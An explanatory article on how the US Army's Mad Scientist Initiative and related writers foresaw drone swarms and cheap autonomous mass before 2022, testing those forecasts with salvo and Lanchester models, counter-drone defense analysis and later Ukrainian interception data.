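# The US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative on drone swarms and cheap autonomous mass before 2022

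## What was the Mad Scientist Initiative, and what did its writers mean by a swarm?

The Army Mad Scientist Initiative is a United States Army program that studies what war may look like decades ahead. Until October 2025 it belonged to the intelligence staff, or G-2, of Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), the headquarters responsible for the Army's doctrine and schools. Between 2017 and early 2022 its staff and guests repeatedly described a battlefield crowded with small, cheap machines that organize themselves. Drones played a large part in the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 and in Ukraine from 2022, so that description can now be compared with events.

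### A small staff and many guests

The program first ran from 2000 to 2010 and lapsed because of constant deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?*, an early 2018 profile. TRADOC revived it in 2015. At the time of the profile, it had a team of five under Lee Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer turned civil servant. Grubbs called the team "connective tissue" because he reasoned that most of the knowledge the Army would need lay outside the Defense Department. The team asked what conditions, threats and technologies the Army's forces should expect to meet between 2030 and 2050, which the Army calls the operational environment.

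Universities and research institutes hosted the conferences. The team invited about 125 people to each and, because the conferences were unclassified, streamed them to an average online audience of 500. Between conferences it put out open "calls for ideas". *Small Wars Journal*, an online magazine on irregular warfare, helped spread the calls, and its *Mad Scientists Initiative* page describes the aim as reaching "outsiders and unconventional sources". The initiative started a blog open to guest authors around the end of 2017, and its podcast, *The Convergence*, was running by early 2020. It also held webinars, including one in September 2020 on defense against drones, the subject of the U.S. Army's *Swarm warning*.

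In October 2025 the Army merged TRADOC with Army Futures Command to form the Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM, as Edwards (2025) reported in *Army Futures Command, TRADOC Merge to Form T2COM*. The initiative, which had been part of TRADOC, continued after the merger. Small Wars Journal's *Army Mad Scientist Laboratory Launches New Virtual Speaker Series* (2026) announced a new series of talks that April and gave a T2COM address for the blog.

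### Which of its texts are official

The writings differ a good deal in authority. TRADOC Pamphlet 525-92, *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Warfare*, dated 7 October 2019, ranks highest. It is an official publication for which the G-2 is responsible, and it applies to every Army activity that develops doctrine, organization, training or equipment. The pamphlet credits Mad Scientist with "critical inputs, thoughts, and lessons about the future" as one of several contributors, alongside war games and studies by Army Futures Command and the G-2's own monitoring of twelve trends. Much of the thinking in it probably predates its publication, since GovCIO Media described an Army assessment with almost the same title in early 2018.

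Lieutenant General Theodore Martin, TRADOC's deputy commander, wrote in the foreword that the assessment "does not seek to predict the future" and only describes an environment that is still evolving. That disclaimer is only partly convincing, because the second chapter opens under the heading "Forecasting the future" and the pamphlet divides the coming decades into two dated periods. In the Era of Accelerated Human Progress, up to 2035, rivals use new technology and doctrine to challenge American forces. In the Era of Contested Equality, from 2035 to 2050, the character of warfare changes. It is fair to check these dated claims for accuracy, but TRADOC offered them as a setting for training and planning and put no probabilities on them.

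Blog posts carry much less authority than the pamphlet, because they come with a disclaimer and give only their writers' views. Grubbs told GovCIO Media that he wanted ideas that differed from the team's own and was considering having a resident contrarian. He seems to have found one. A list of the blog's addresses kept by archivists at UC Santa Barbara includes several posts headed "Tenth Man", some of them subtitled as challenges to the Army's assumptions. The list also includes short stories and writing contests, and its numbering passes 500. With so many posts by so many writers, some predictions were bound to come true, so finding one that did is weak evidence of what the Army as an institution believed.

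Conference talks are also personal opinion, even when the speaker wore a uniform. The Army's own summaries of them carry somewhat more weight because officials chose which points to repeat, but repeating a point does not mean adopting it. The title "mad scientist" does not imply an Army post either. On the podcast episode for the U.S. Army War College's *InfoSwarms*, the host introduced Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher and consultant who has written widely on drone swarms, as a "self-proclaimed" mad scientist.

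### The March 2017 conference at Georgia Tech

The conference closest to the subject of swarms was "Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy", held at Georgia Tech in Atlanta on 7 and 8 March 2017. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Georgia Tech Hosts Mad Scientists for U.S. Army Symposium* (2017) reports that more than 100 people registered and more than 200 were watching online at any given time. TRADOC's official agenda, *Robotics, AI, & Autonomy* (2017), lists an hour on the first afternoon for "Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms" by Charles Pippin, a senior research scientist at the institute. On the second day, Magnus Egerstedt, head of Georgia Tech's robotics institute, spoke about how people and robots interact, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, spoke about unmanned and autonomous systems. Alexander Kott of the Army Research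 Laboratory gave a talk called "The Network is the Robot". Swarms were one of many themes, which also included manufacturing, IBM's Watson and the uses of science fiction.

A technical report followed on 5 June 2017. The conference archive, TRADOC's *Robotics, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, lists 2,445 downloads for the report and 445 for the video of Pippin's talk. The following January, the U.S. Army (2018) summarized the conference's key themes. The first was that all things in the future operational environment would be "smart, connected and self-organizing". This is close to a description of a swarm, but applied to everything. It includes no date or numbers, so it is hard to see what would count against it.

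Army officials at the meeting were more guarded. Augustus Fountain, a deputy chief scientist, complained that algorithms lacked funding and that even the slickest platform would not work without the right ones, as Kimmons (2017) reported in *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*. Robert Sadowski, the Army's chief roboticist, promised that people would control any decision to kill. The Army released the strategy in Kimmons's headline on 8 March, the day the conference closed. It included swarms of robots scouting enemy terrain ahead of the troops, and gave 2040 as the date for fully integrating autonomous systems into the force. The Army later said the 2017 conferences had helped develop its "Robotics and Autonomy Strategy". If that means the same document, the Georgia Tech meeting can hardly have shaped it, except through the preparations.

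### Swarm, mass and autonomy

A hundred small drones could search a town of a hundred blocks in several ways. Each drone could have its own pilot, who watches its video. Planners could instead load a route into every drone before take-off, and each would fly its route whatever happened to the rest. Or one person could order the whole group to search the town, and the drones would divide the blocks among themselves.

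From a rooftop in the town, the three groups of a hundred drones might look alike, with each drone searching one block. If defenders shoot down ten drones from the piloted group, the remaining pilots can cover the gap if somebody notices it and reassigns them. If the drones follow preset routes, ten blocks go unsearched. Only the third group, whose drones divide the work themselves, is a swarm. Its remaining ninety drones can share out the missing blocks, a behavior that Kallenborn calls self-healing.

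Scharre distinguished a swarm from other groups of drones by how a person controls it. In an interview the month after the conference, which Roght (2017) published as *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he first described a large drone such as the Global Hawk, which flies where its operator sends it and then waits for another task. He said one person can direct fewer than ten aircraft this way, just as an infantry fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not twenty. If the operator instead tasks the group as a single unit, one order can direct 50, 100 or 1,000 machines, and the number hardly matters to the operator. Scharre compared this to small children playing soccer, who all follow the ball without anyone telling each child where to run.

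Kallenborn defines a drone swarm by its machines instead, as several unmanned platforms or weapons that share an objective and change their behavior based on communication with one another. The two definitions mostly agree, but some groups of drones could meet only one of them. Scharre mentioned swarms that cover an area by simple rules, such as staying neither too close to their neighbors nor too far from them. Drones could follow that rule with cameras and no radios, which would satisfy Scharre's definition but, read strictly, not Kallenborn's. The difference matters in practice because an enemy can jam a radio link. Both definitions describe a group of machines that coordinate with one another and take direction as a group.

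Kallenborn's own example of a swarm, the thousand drones that drew the Olympic rings and a flying dove at the 2018 Winter Games, may not be one. If a choreographer wrote every flight path beforehand, the drones were flying preset routes, not swarming. The Defense Department's information center for defense systems, DSIAC, says on its *swarm systems* pages that swarming is a debated term whose definition varies by organization. Journalists often use the word for any large number of drones in the air.

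A swarm is different from mass and autonomy. Mass is combat power that comes from numbers, and cheap mass means many machines that a force can afford to lose. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine navigates, coordinates or selects targets without a person directing each step. A hundred piloted drones have mass even though they have very little autonomy, while a single Global Hawk is somewhat autonomous but has no mass. A swarm needs autonomy in coordination but not in the choice of targets. Sadowski's promise about lethal decisions was therefore compatible with swarms as long as a person still approved each attack, which would be difficult with a thousand machines in the air.

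### What could fly at the time

When Pippin spoke in Atlanta, he could draw on results from a recent experiment. On 9 February 2017, his institute and the Naval Postgraduate School flew two swarms against each other at Camp Roberts in California. Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* describes this as the first live engagement between two swarms of unmanned aircraft. Each side launched ten Zephyrs, small propeller-driven aircraft with foam wings, but two had technical trouble at launch, which left ten against eight. The teams flew three sorties to compare algorithms, using physically identical aircraft so that any difference in performance would come from the software. People sent only high-level commands, such as the one to engage.

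By the definitions above, these were real swarms, because the aircraft communicated over Wi-Fi and worked as teams. But the test was easier than combat. The aircraft could not shoot, so a computer on the ground decided when one of them would have been in a position to attack. Safety pilots stood by to take over. Most important, every aircraft received the GPS positions of all the others, including its opponents. An enemy would not broadcast its position, and the researchers left the job of finding it to cameras and radars that later aircraft would carry. The test showed that the aircraft could cooperate, but not whether they could detect an enemy well enough to fight.

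The larger effort was OFFSET, short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2017. DARPA wanted to give a small infantry unit up to 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Timothy Chung, the program's manager, set out the steps in a 2021 briefing, *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*. A swarm of 50 would isolate an objective across two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes. A swarm of 100 would carry out a raid across four blocks in one to two hours, and 250 would seize key terrain across eight blocks in four to six hours. For Chung, the difficulty came from the number of machines, how capable each one is, how fluidly the group coordinates, how many types it mixes, and how a person interacts with the whole.

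To make the work manageable, the contractors built a library of ready-made tactics. An operator could pick "surveil area" or "cordon building" from a tablet or a virtual-reality display, and the software turned the choice into movements for each robot. This was meant to imitate a commander's orders to soldiers. Chung told Steinquest that he did not want 100 to 250 troops "running around with joysticks in their hands" (*Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, 2021).

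That last experiment took place in Kentucky on 16 November 2021. More than 100 robots mapped a training site and identified a high-value target while avoiding simulated enemies. John Watson, who ran training at the base, estimated that the same reconnaissance would take more than a company of soldiers on foot, and that one soldier could do it with a finished system. The system was still some way from finished. DARPA's engineers, not soldiers, commanded the swarm, and the agency gave no date for fielding it. The swarm also seems to have been well short of 250 robots, since the number given was "over 100".

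OFFSET also made perception easier for the robots, much as the Camp Roberts test had. For an earlier experiment, in August 2020, the organizers fitted a mock town with more than five kilometers of network cable and 811 AprilTags, square printed markers that a camera can read far more easily than it can recognize a gunman in a window. Chung's list of needs after OFFSET began with robots agile enough for city streets and included ways to recharge, resupply and recover a swarm in the field.

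These were advanced trials for their day. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, most swarm research still took place in simulation or in laboratories, and outdoor tests usually involved just a few drones on simple missions. The *Bulletin* article also noted that making drones small and cheap enough to buy in large numbers makes it harder for them to coordinate, because they have little room for the batteries, processors, radios and sensors they need to do so.

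## Why did they expect cheap machines in large numbers to beat expensive ones?

The Army's official case for cheap mass is in chapters 5 to 7 of the 2019 pamphlet. It starts with sensors that make it hard to hide, goes on to attacks too large for a defense to stop, and ends with the price of each side's weapons. The pamphlet contains no equations, but later writers have used old ones that help show when the argument holds.

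### From finding a target to saturating its defenses

TRADOC expected that by mid-century most armies would watch the battlefield with satellites, networked radars, drones and drone swarms, and that these sensors would be "far cheaper to produce than to create technology to defeat them". A force that wanted to stay hidden would generally have to stop moving and transmitting. It could also go underground, spread out, relocate constantly or shelter in a dense city. TRADOC did not think an army could destroy all the sensors watching it, and expected deception to work better. The pamphlet gives no prices for sensors or countermeasures, and supports the claim about cost only with a footnote to a 2015 work by Shawn Brimley of the Center for a New American Security.

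After finding a target, an attacker still has to get past its defenses. TRADOC wrote that the attacker must win a "salvo competition" by making its attacks larger and faster, perhaps with smaller weapons carried by more aircraft or vehicles. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, had earlier expressed the idea in equations for warships firing missiles at each other. In their simplest form, the number of weapons that get through is the number fired minus the number the defense can stop.

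Suppose a battery can stop 20 drones in the time they take to arrive. If the attacker sends 20, none gets through. If it sends 25, five get through, and if it sends 50, thirty do. Doubling the attack from 25 to 50 produces six times as many hits. The attacker also gains by sending the drones all at once. If the 50 come in two groups of 25 and the crew has time to reload in between, only ten get through. But a battery that could stop 60 would defeat all of these attacks, so saturation favors the attacker only while adding drones is easier than adding defenses.

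TRADOC wrote of a "cost curve competition" in which new technology could produce many inexpensive systems that could overcome expensive ones. Chapter 5 is firmer, describing swarms of "small, cheap, scalable, and disposable unmanned systems" that are used on both attack and defense and create "targeting dilemmas" for expensive defenses. A crew under attack must either fire a costly interceptor at a cheap drone or risk letting it through.

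The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, which covers a recent war, estimates that air defense often costs five to a hundred times as much as firing a weapon like the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, though that may still be worth paying to save a power station. The more serious danger is that the defender runs out of interceptors, and the article describes outlasting the defenders' limited stocks as part of Iran's strategy.

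Chapter 7 has a different argument for cheap machines, which does not depend on saturation. TRADOC expected a war between well-equipped powers to destroy people and equipment so fast that an army might manage only a short campaign before having to replace them. Armies would therefore have to balance their best equipment against "less-capable, cheaper alternatives", and soldiers against robots. By this argument, a cheap machine is useful because a factory can quickly build another. The machine need not be part of a swarm, and it could have a human pilot.

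TRADOC expected commanders to choose "along a sliding scale between mass and precision", trading off capability, effect and cost, and did not conclude that cheap weapons would always win. For example, a commander might prefer a single accurate missile to destroy one bridge, but many small weapons to stop fifty scattered trucks. The pamphlet also describes precision spreading to every level of the force. If cheap weapons become accurate too, a commander has less need to choose between mass and precision. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* credits the political scientist Michael Horowitz with coining the term "precise mass" for cheap one-way drones with the accuracy that only costly cruise missiles used to have.

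### Which years the forecasts covered

Almost all of this reasoning is about 2035 to 2050. A chapter on the Era of Contested Equality describes the competitions between finders and hiders and between strikers and "shielders", TRADOC's word for defenders. The passage on disposable swarms describes war "by mid-century".

TRADOC put "Multi-Domain Swarms" first in a list of possible game changers up to 2035. It described them as massed, coordinated, fast teams of identical or mixed machines, able to overwhelm their targets. They would give a decisive edge "if matured and fielded" against an enemy who could not match them. The entry does not mention price. TRADOC thus thought swarms might saturate defenses before 2035, but applied its argument about cheap systems defeating expensive ones only to the period after that. Lasers and radio-frequency weapons, its main technical answer to swarms, are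 on the list of game changers for 2050.

The forecast covered 2017 to 2035, so a swarm attack in 2020 would fit it as well as one in 2034. An officer deciding what to buy in 2019 could not have learned from the forecast how urgent the problem was.

Two years later TRADOC thought the Army's rivals might catch up sooner. TRADOC's *The Operational Environment (2021-2030)* describes four possible futures after the COVID-19 pandemic. In the one where the pandemic changes little, China and Russia move steadily toward contested equality around 2030 rather than 2035. In the one TRADOC considered most likely, events speed up and the two countries pose a significant challenge by 2025 to 2028. The key judgments at the front do not mention swarms. They list cyberattacks, long-range precision weapons, ground-based air defense and electronic warfare as the capabilities in which the two rivals had gained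 an edge. Drones appear in a list of ways China and Russia could keep American forces at a distance, and again as carriers of Chinese jamming equipment.

The key judgments come closest to cheap mass where TRADOC saw an opportunity for the US Army to make up for its rivals' greater capacity in equipment, partly with "cost-informed systems more easily produced at scale". That description could apply to trucks or artillery shells as well as to drones, and such systems would not have to organize themselves.

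TRADOC called the 2021 assessment an addendum, considered the pamphlet's basic tenets still valid, and pointed to a separate Army Futures Command pamphlet covering 2035 to 2050. But an officer who read only the key judgments would not have learned that swarms were a threat in the coming decade.

### Why mass might return, and who doubted it

Zachery Tyson Brown titled a post on the initiative's blog "Jomini's Revenge: Mass Strikes Back!" Antoine-Henri Jomini was a Swiss officer who served under Napoleon and taught that a commander should concentrate superior force at the decisive point. Armies have since spread out as weapons have become deadlier.

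*Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018), a Dupuy Institute essay from outside the initiative, gives a reason to expect mass to matter more again. It followed a Twitter thread on swarms and mass that Paul Scharre had posted the day before. Trevor Dupuy, the historian after whom the institute is named, believed that soldiers dispersed mainly because they were afraid. Robots feel no fear and commanders can accept losing them, so cheap robots alongside human units might "restore the primacy of mass".

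Fear can explain only part of why soldiers spread out, however. They also do it because one shell can kill everyone standing close together, and it would destroy a tight group of robots just as well. Robots could mass under fire only if they were cheap enough to lose in large numbers or hard enough to hit.

Cheap machines may also make it harder to mass people. The U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* says that an army needs mass to take and hold ground, but on a battlefield full of cheap drones "that same mass gets you killed". Scharre's think tank, CNAS (2024), similarly found that drones made it difficult for both armies in Ukraine to concentrate their forces. If armies do mass again, they may mass drones while keeping their soldiers dispersed.

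Zachary Kallenborn asked on the blog "How Big of a Deal are Drone Swarms?" In an earlier study for the Air Force, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, he had asked whether swarms belonged in the same class as nuclear, chemical and biological arms. By 2022 he was also examining how they depend on information. The U.S. Army War College's summary of his "InfoSwarms" article calls swarms "fundamentally information-dependent weapons" and connects them to electronic, cyber, space and psychological warfare. This dependence weakens the argument from numbers, because an enemy who cuts the links between the drones doesn't need to shoot them all down. Size makes the problem worse because, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a large swarm needs a lot of bandwidth and its commander has to keep track of many machines at once.

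Other guests doubted the whole style of forecasting. Collin Meisel and Jonathan Moyer, who study long-term global trends at the University of Denver, wrote a post called "On Hype and Hyperwar". According to a summary from their institute, the Pardee Center, they urged readers to replace science-fiction-inspired futurism with studies grounded in data. They preferred to look at slow changes in population and in the economies of the great powers and the developing world. Their argument does not show that swarms would fail, and it may even help the case for cheap mass, since a country with a larger economy can usually build more machines. But it is a fair complaint about a forecast that puts swarms underground and on the sea by mid-century without giving production figures.

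The blog also carried "The Myth of Agincourt and Lessons on Army Modernization". Popular histories often credit the English victory at Agincourt in 1415 to the longbow. The title of a later post states that, from English longbows to Azerbaijani drones, Army modernization "still means more than materiel". In its official 2021 assessment, TRADOC similarly warned that an advantage in equipment "may be fleeting" and expected the side with the best people and the best approach to come out ahead.

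One reader of the Dupuy Institute's essay objected to its title, a familiar saying, arguing that the result would always depend on both sides' numbers and quality. That is true, but it leaves open how many poor machines it takes to beat a good one.

### What Lanchester's equations add

In 1916 Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, tried to answer that question for aircraft. Suppose side A has A aircraft and side B has B. Each A aircraft destroys enemies at a rate a, and each B aircraft at a rate b. If every aircraft can always find an opponent to shoot at, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

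dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. Side A therefore wins if aA² is larger than bB² at the start. Lanchester's result is called the square law because a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its units and to the square of their number. Aircraft that are nine times as effective therefore lose to a force slightly more than three times as large.

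Burdette (2026) and six colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, compared quantity and quality in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The initiative did not make the study's calculation, which appeared years after the pamphlet. As ScienceBlog recounts it, one side has 300 advanced autonomous fighters, each worth nine opponents, and the other has 950 cheaper aircraft. Under the square law, the advanced side has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper side has 950², or 902,500. The cheaper side wins with about 304 aircraft left.

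The ratio of nine comes from 1945. The RAND team estimated that Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller plane, and thought this was probably about as large an advantage as anyone could get over a sophisticated enemy. ScienceBlog adds that the cheaper force wins "every time". The model does not support that, because small changes reverse the result:

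| Change to the example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| None: square law, all 950 arrive together | Cheap side | about 304 |
| Each advanced aircraft is worth 11 opponents | Advanced side | about 89 |
| The cheap aircraft arrive in two groups of 475 | Advanced side | about 200 |
| The linear law applies | Advanced side | about 194 |

The case of the two groups shows why coordination matters so much to the argument for swarms. The cheap side has the same 950 aircraft but loses all of them, because its first 475 are lost before the rest arrive.

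Lanchester's linear law applies when extra numbers do not let a force concentrate its fire. Strength is then quality multiplied by numbers, not numbers squared, so the advanced side has 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950. The law fits a series of duels, such as a fight in a narrow passage where most of the larger force has to wait its turn. It also fits cases where shooters fire into an area without seeing individual targets. Davies explains in *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* that a larger army on a wide front can fire more but also gives the enemy more to hit, and the two effects cancel out.

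ScienceBlog describes the advanced fighters as able to kill nine aircraft for every one they lose. If that ratio held against any number of opponents, the linear law would apply and they would win easily. Under the square law, they achieve it only while the two sides have equal numbers. Against 950 opponents, they destroy about two for each loss.

Drones could fight under either condition. In open sky with good sensors, many of them can attack the same target and move on to another when it is gone, so the square law roughly applies. When they search for soldiers hidden in a city, what they hit depends on how many soldiers there are to find, and the linear law fits better. The pamphlet's claim about sensors therefore matters to its claim about cost, because numbers count for more when the battlefield is more transparent.

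The RAND team was less confident than TRADOC that the battlefield would become transparent. According to ScienceBlog, they expected AI to direct decoys, false radio traffic and the timing of movements to hide real forces among fakes. They also noted that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning no known method can solve every case quickly. This limits perfect answers, but a rough answer that arrives in time may be good enough to aim a weapon.

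RAND estimated that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20. The robot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or trained pilot, and an air force can store it for years, like a missile. Suppose a J-20 were nine times as effective as one robot. Under the square law, three robots would match each J-20 at about two-thirds of its price, while the linear law would require nine robots at nearly twice its price. Whether the robots save money therefore depends on how the battle is fought.

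Lanchester's equations suit robotic fighters that survive one fight and go on to the next. The salvo model suits one-way attack drones better, because a drone that hits its target is destroyed too. Both models assume that every weapon can damage its target. Similarly, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that cheap unmanned systems could help the United States defeat a larger force, provided each machine is good enough for its part of the mission. No small drone is good enough against some targets, and an article from the Hoover Institution gives the example of hardened and deeply buried ones. Sending more drones against a bunker does not help if their warheads cannot get through its roof.

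## How did they expect swarms to be stopped, and what has worked since?

On 16 September 2020 the Mad Scientist Initiative held an online panel on the future of unmanned aircraft. Its three speakers agreed that swarms worried them most. They offered principles for a defense but no finished design, and the fighting since 2022 gives some evidence of how well those principles work.

### The panel of September 2020

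David Goldstein, who led a counter-drone team at the Army's Armaments Center, said that there was no single solution to drones and that the best defense would combine several kinds of sensors and weapons, according to the U.S. Army. Some detectors compare what they pick up with a library of known threats, and he warned that a new drone would not be in the library. He also called drones the "next evolution in IEDs" because, like the improvised bombs that insurgents planted beside roads in Iraq and Afghanistan, they are hard to detect, identify and deter.

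The comparison to roadside bombs suits a single homemade drone better than a swarm, because roadside bombs cannot converge on one vehicle as a swarm can. Goldstein said of swarms that "we don't know the extent of what they are capable of".

Zachary Kallenborn wanted the military to consider giving counter-drone equipment to every fire team, a group of about four soldiers. He reasoned that drone swarms could be cheap and widespread, so even the smallest units had to be ready for them. But the military would first have to weigh drones against the other dangers a team faces, and consider what the team would lose by giving up whatever equipment the new gear replaced.

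Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organization CNA, said that Russian forces had logged tens of thousands of hours of drone flights in Syria and that Russia's military leaders had come to regard combat without drones as "unthinkable". Russia was also relying less on foreign manufacturers, he said. His contribution was the best supported because it described what an army had already done, but it was about drones in general rather than swarms.

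The Army's account also quotes Major General Sean Gainey, who ran the Pentagon's office for countering small drones but was not one of the listed panelists. His office had cut 40 candidate systems to seven, plus a single command-and-control system. A short list simplifies buying and training but makes a force slower to respond to the kind of unfamiliar drone that worried Goldstein.

Nobody had a good model of combat against large drone swarms at the time. *Defending Against Large Drone Swarms Is Focus of Playbook* (Hoag, 2020) described an attempt by the Naval Postgraduate School to work out the best tactics mathematically. Existing software could not handle all the moves open to each drone. Isaac Kaminer, one of the project's leaders, said it was "really hard to know how to defend" against a large swarm.

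### The layers of defense, and what saturation does to them

To stop a drone, a crew must detect it, track it, decide whether it is hostile, choose a weapon, fire and check the result. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the think tank CNAS, notes that the crew usually has only minutes to do all this. If each drone takes 15 seconds of the crew's attention and the attack lasts five minutes, the crew can deal with 20 drones. Any more will get through, even if the crew still has ammunition. Sensors with a longer range would give the crew more time, and automation could reduce the time spent on each drone.

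Detection is often the hardest step. Engineers designed older air-defense radars to find fast jets at high altitude, but small drones fly low and slowly. An article from NDU Press (2020) called existing systems "tragically unable" to detect or engage them. Radar also gives away its own position. *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* (Casey, 2025), by a tank officer in the Kansas National Guard, compares it to a spotlight, which can be seen from much farther away than it can illuminate. Cameras and microphones transmit nothing but give less precise locations. Ukraine has fixed microphones to cell phone towers to listen for Shahed drones. Such acoustic sensors need a library of engine sounds, so Goldstein's warning applies to them too. When many drones arrive at once, the main difficulty is identification. A radar can follow many objects at the same time, but somebody still has to decide which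 are hostile, and every decoy is another object to assess.

Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link or satellite navigation with noise. *From Electronic Warfare to Cyber and Beyond*, Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reported that more than 70 percent of counter-drone systems included a jammer in 2022. Jamming copes with large numbers better than most defenses because noise on one frequency affects every drone in range that is receiving on it. Variety within a swarm is a bigger problem than size, because jamming a link has no effect on drones that don't use it.

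Guns and missiles can destroy a drone however it is steered, but they run out of ammunition. The Army's Avenger vehicle carries eight Stinger missiles, so a ninth drone would arrive before the crew had reloaded. Guns are cheaper to fire but have a short range, and several gunners shooting at the same fast target have to coordinate. An enemy can also use up the defenders' ammunition slowly, through repeated small attacks. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe attacks by Iranian-backed militias on American bases in Iraq and Syria in October 2023, usually with only one or two drones each. Crews stopped most of the drones, but a few got through and injured troops, and months of such attacks ran down the stock of interceptors.

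TRADOC expected lasers and radio-frequency weapons to become "more practical" by mid-century, as their power sources became lighter and easier to carry. A laser needs no ammunition, but it has to stay on one target until the damage is done, so enough drones arriving together can still overwhelm it. High-powered microwaves spread over a wider area and can disable the electronics of several drones at once. TRADOC said only that they "may be able to clear limited corridors" through an enemy's sensors. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the technology most capable of defeating swarms, but they also criticize the Pentagon for testing its defenses against unrealistic imitations of enemy drones and for running crude trials of electromagnetic weapons. Until the tests improve, their high rating of microwaves is a better reason to keep developing them than to rely on them.

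A defender can also send up drones of its own, as TRADOC expected. If each interceptor can hit only one attacker, fifty attackers require at least fifty interceptors, and more if some miss. Whether the attackers overwhelm the defense then depends on which side can build and launch more drones in time, but the defender no longer has to pay for a missile to stop each one.

### What an interception costs

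The Council on Foreign Relations puts the defender's spending at five to 100 times the attacker's. Suppose 100 drones like the Shahed-136 attack, and the defender fires a $4 million Patriot interceptor at each, spending $400 million. If that is 100 times what the attacker spent, the drones cost $4 million in total, or about $40,000 each. At the bottom of the range, the defender would still spend $20 million to stop the same drones.

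The defender loses this exchange in both cases, but whether to fire also depends on what the drone would destroy. If a Patriot hits nine times out of ten, a $4 million shot is worthwhile when the drone would otherwise do more than about $4.4 million of damage. That easily justifies firing to protect a power station, but not a parked truck. If missiles are scarce, the crew must also consider what might arrive next, because a Patriot fired at a drone can't be used against a ballistic missile. In October 2026 Ukraine was still asking for better defenses against ballistic missiles.

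The attacker also pays for the drones that are stopped. If a defense stops 89 percent of them, about nine must fly for one to get through, at a total cost of roughly $360,000. A cheaper interceptor lowers the defender's cost per shot and lets crews fire at drones they would otherwise have to ignore.

### Kallenborn's "InfoSwarms"

Kallenborn's 2022 article "InfoSwarms" looked at how to disrupt a swarm through the information it needs. On the U.S. Army War College podcast, he explained that a single drone usually depends on a link to its operator. A swarm also depends on links among its drones, so a jammer has more to attack. He said "the notion of a swarm stops being meaningful" if the drones cannot communicate with one another.

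Jamming might cripple a swarm that relies on one leader, but a decentralized swarm could pass its messages along other routes. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School were trying to infer from the drones' positions and speeds which one was leading and what strategy the others were following.

Kallenborn also argued that a cyberattack might interfere with the program that divides up a swarm's tasks or, at worst, turn the swarm against its owner. He saw satellites as another weak point because most swarms of the time relied heavily on GPS. He thought psychological warfare mattered least, although an enemy might accuse the United States of using autonomous weapons, a charge that would be hard to disprove without revealing secret code.

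He also recognized the main objection to his argument, which is that jamming has little effect on a drone that needs no instructions, and a drone that navigates by camera can do without GPS. He replied in the Modern War Institute article that autonomy requires more complex computing and so may create new weaknesses. His example was an American RQ-170 drone that Iran captured in 2011 and claimed to have misled with false GPS signals. The case is weak evidence because American officials said the drone's operators had simply lost control of it.

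Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) support his starting point in *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, a survey for the Australian Army. They write that each member of a swarm must be able to communicate and to work out where it is. But they count watching how another machine moves as communication, and this needs no radio.

A more practical limit is that cutting a swarm's links still leaves a mass of drones. If fifty drones have already divided up their targets, jamming the links stops them from covering for losses but may not stop fifty attacks. Kallenborn's method would work best early in an attack, and the defender would still need a way to shoot drones down.

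### What has worked since 2022

Jamming has become less dependable. Casey expected the Drone Buster, a jammer already in American service, to "lose relevance" as more drones received their commands through fiber-optic cable. The jammer also does not work against preprogrammed drones. Kallenborn had foreseen that autonomy would weaken jamming, but cables weaken it even when a pilot still controls the drone. Cables therefore made drones harder to stop without making them a swarm. Jamming still has some use. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) credits electronic warfare with contributing to that month's results.

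Drones that hunt other drones have been the clearest success. Ukraine proved them in combat in 2025, and they began to work at scale in 2026 (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). Ukrainian crews flew nearly 55 percent more interceptor missions in March than in February, and by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russian launches then fell noticeably.

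The advantage did not last. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share Ukraine intercepted began to drop. Harasym and his co-authors blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Manufacturers had to refine new interceptors for the jet-powered drones and mass-produce them.

According to official figures for October, Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 percent. Ukraine destroyed 89 percent of the conventional Shaheds but only 66 percent of the jet-powered ones. If both rates describe the same set of drones, about three in five were jet-powered. At those rates, Russia had to launch about nine conventional drones for one to get through, but only about three jets. A jet could therefore cost three times as much as a conventional Shahed without raising Russia's cost for each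 drone that got through.

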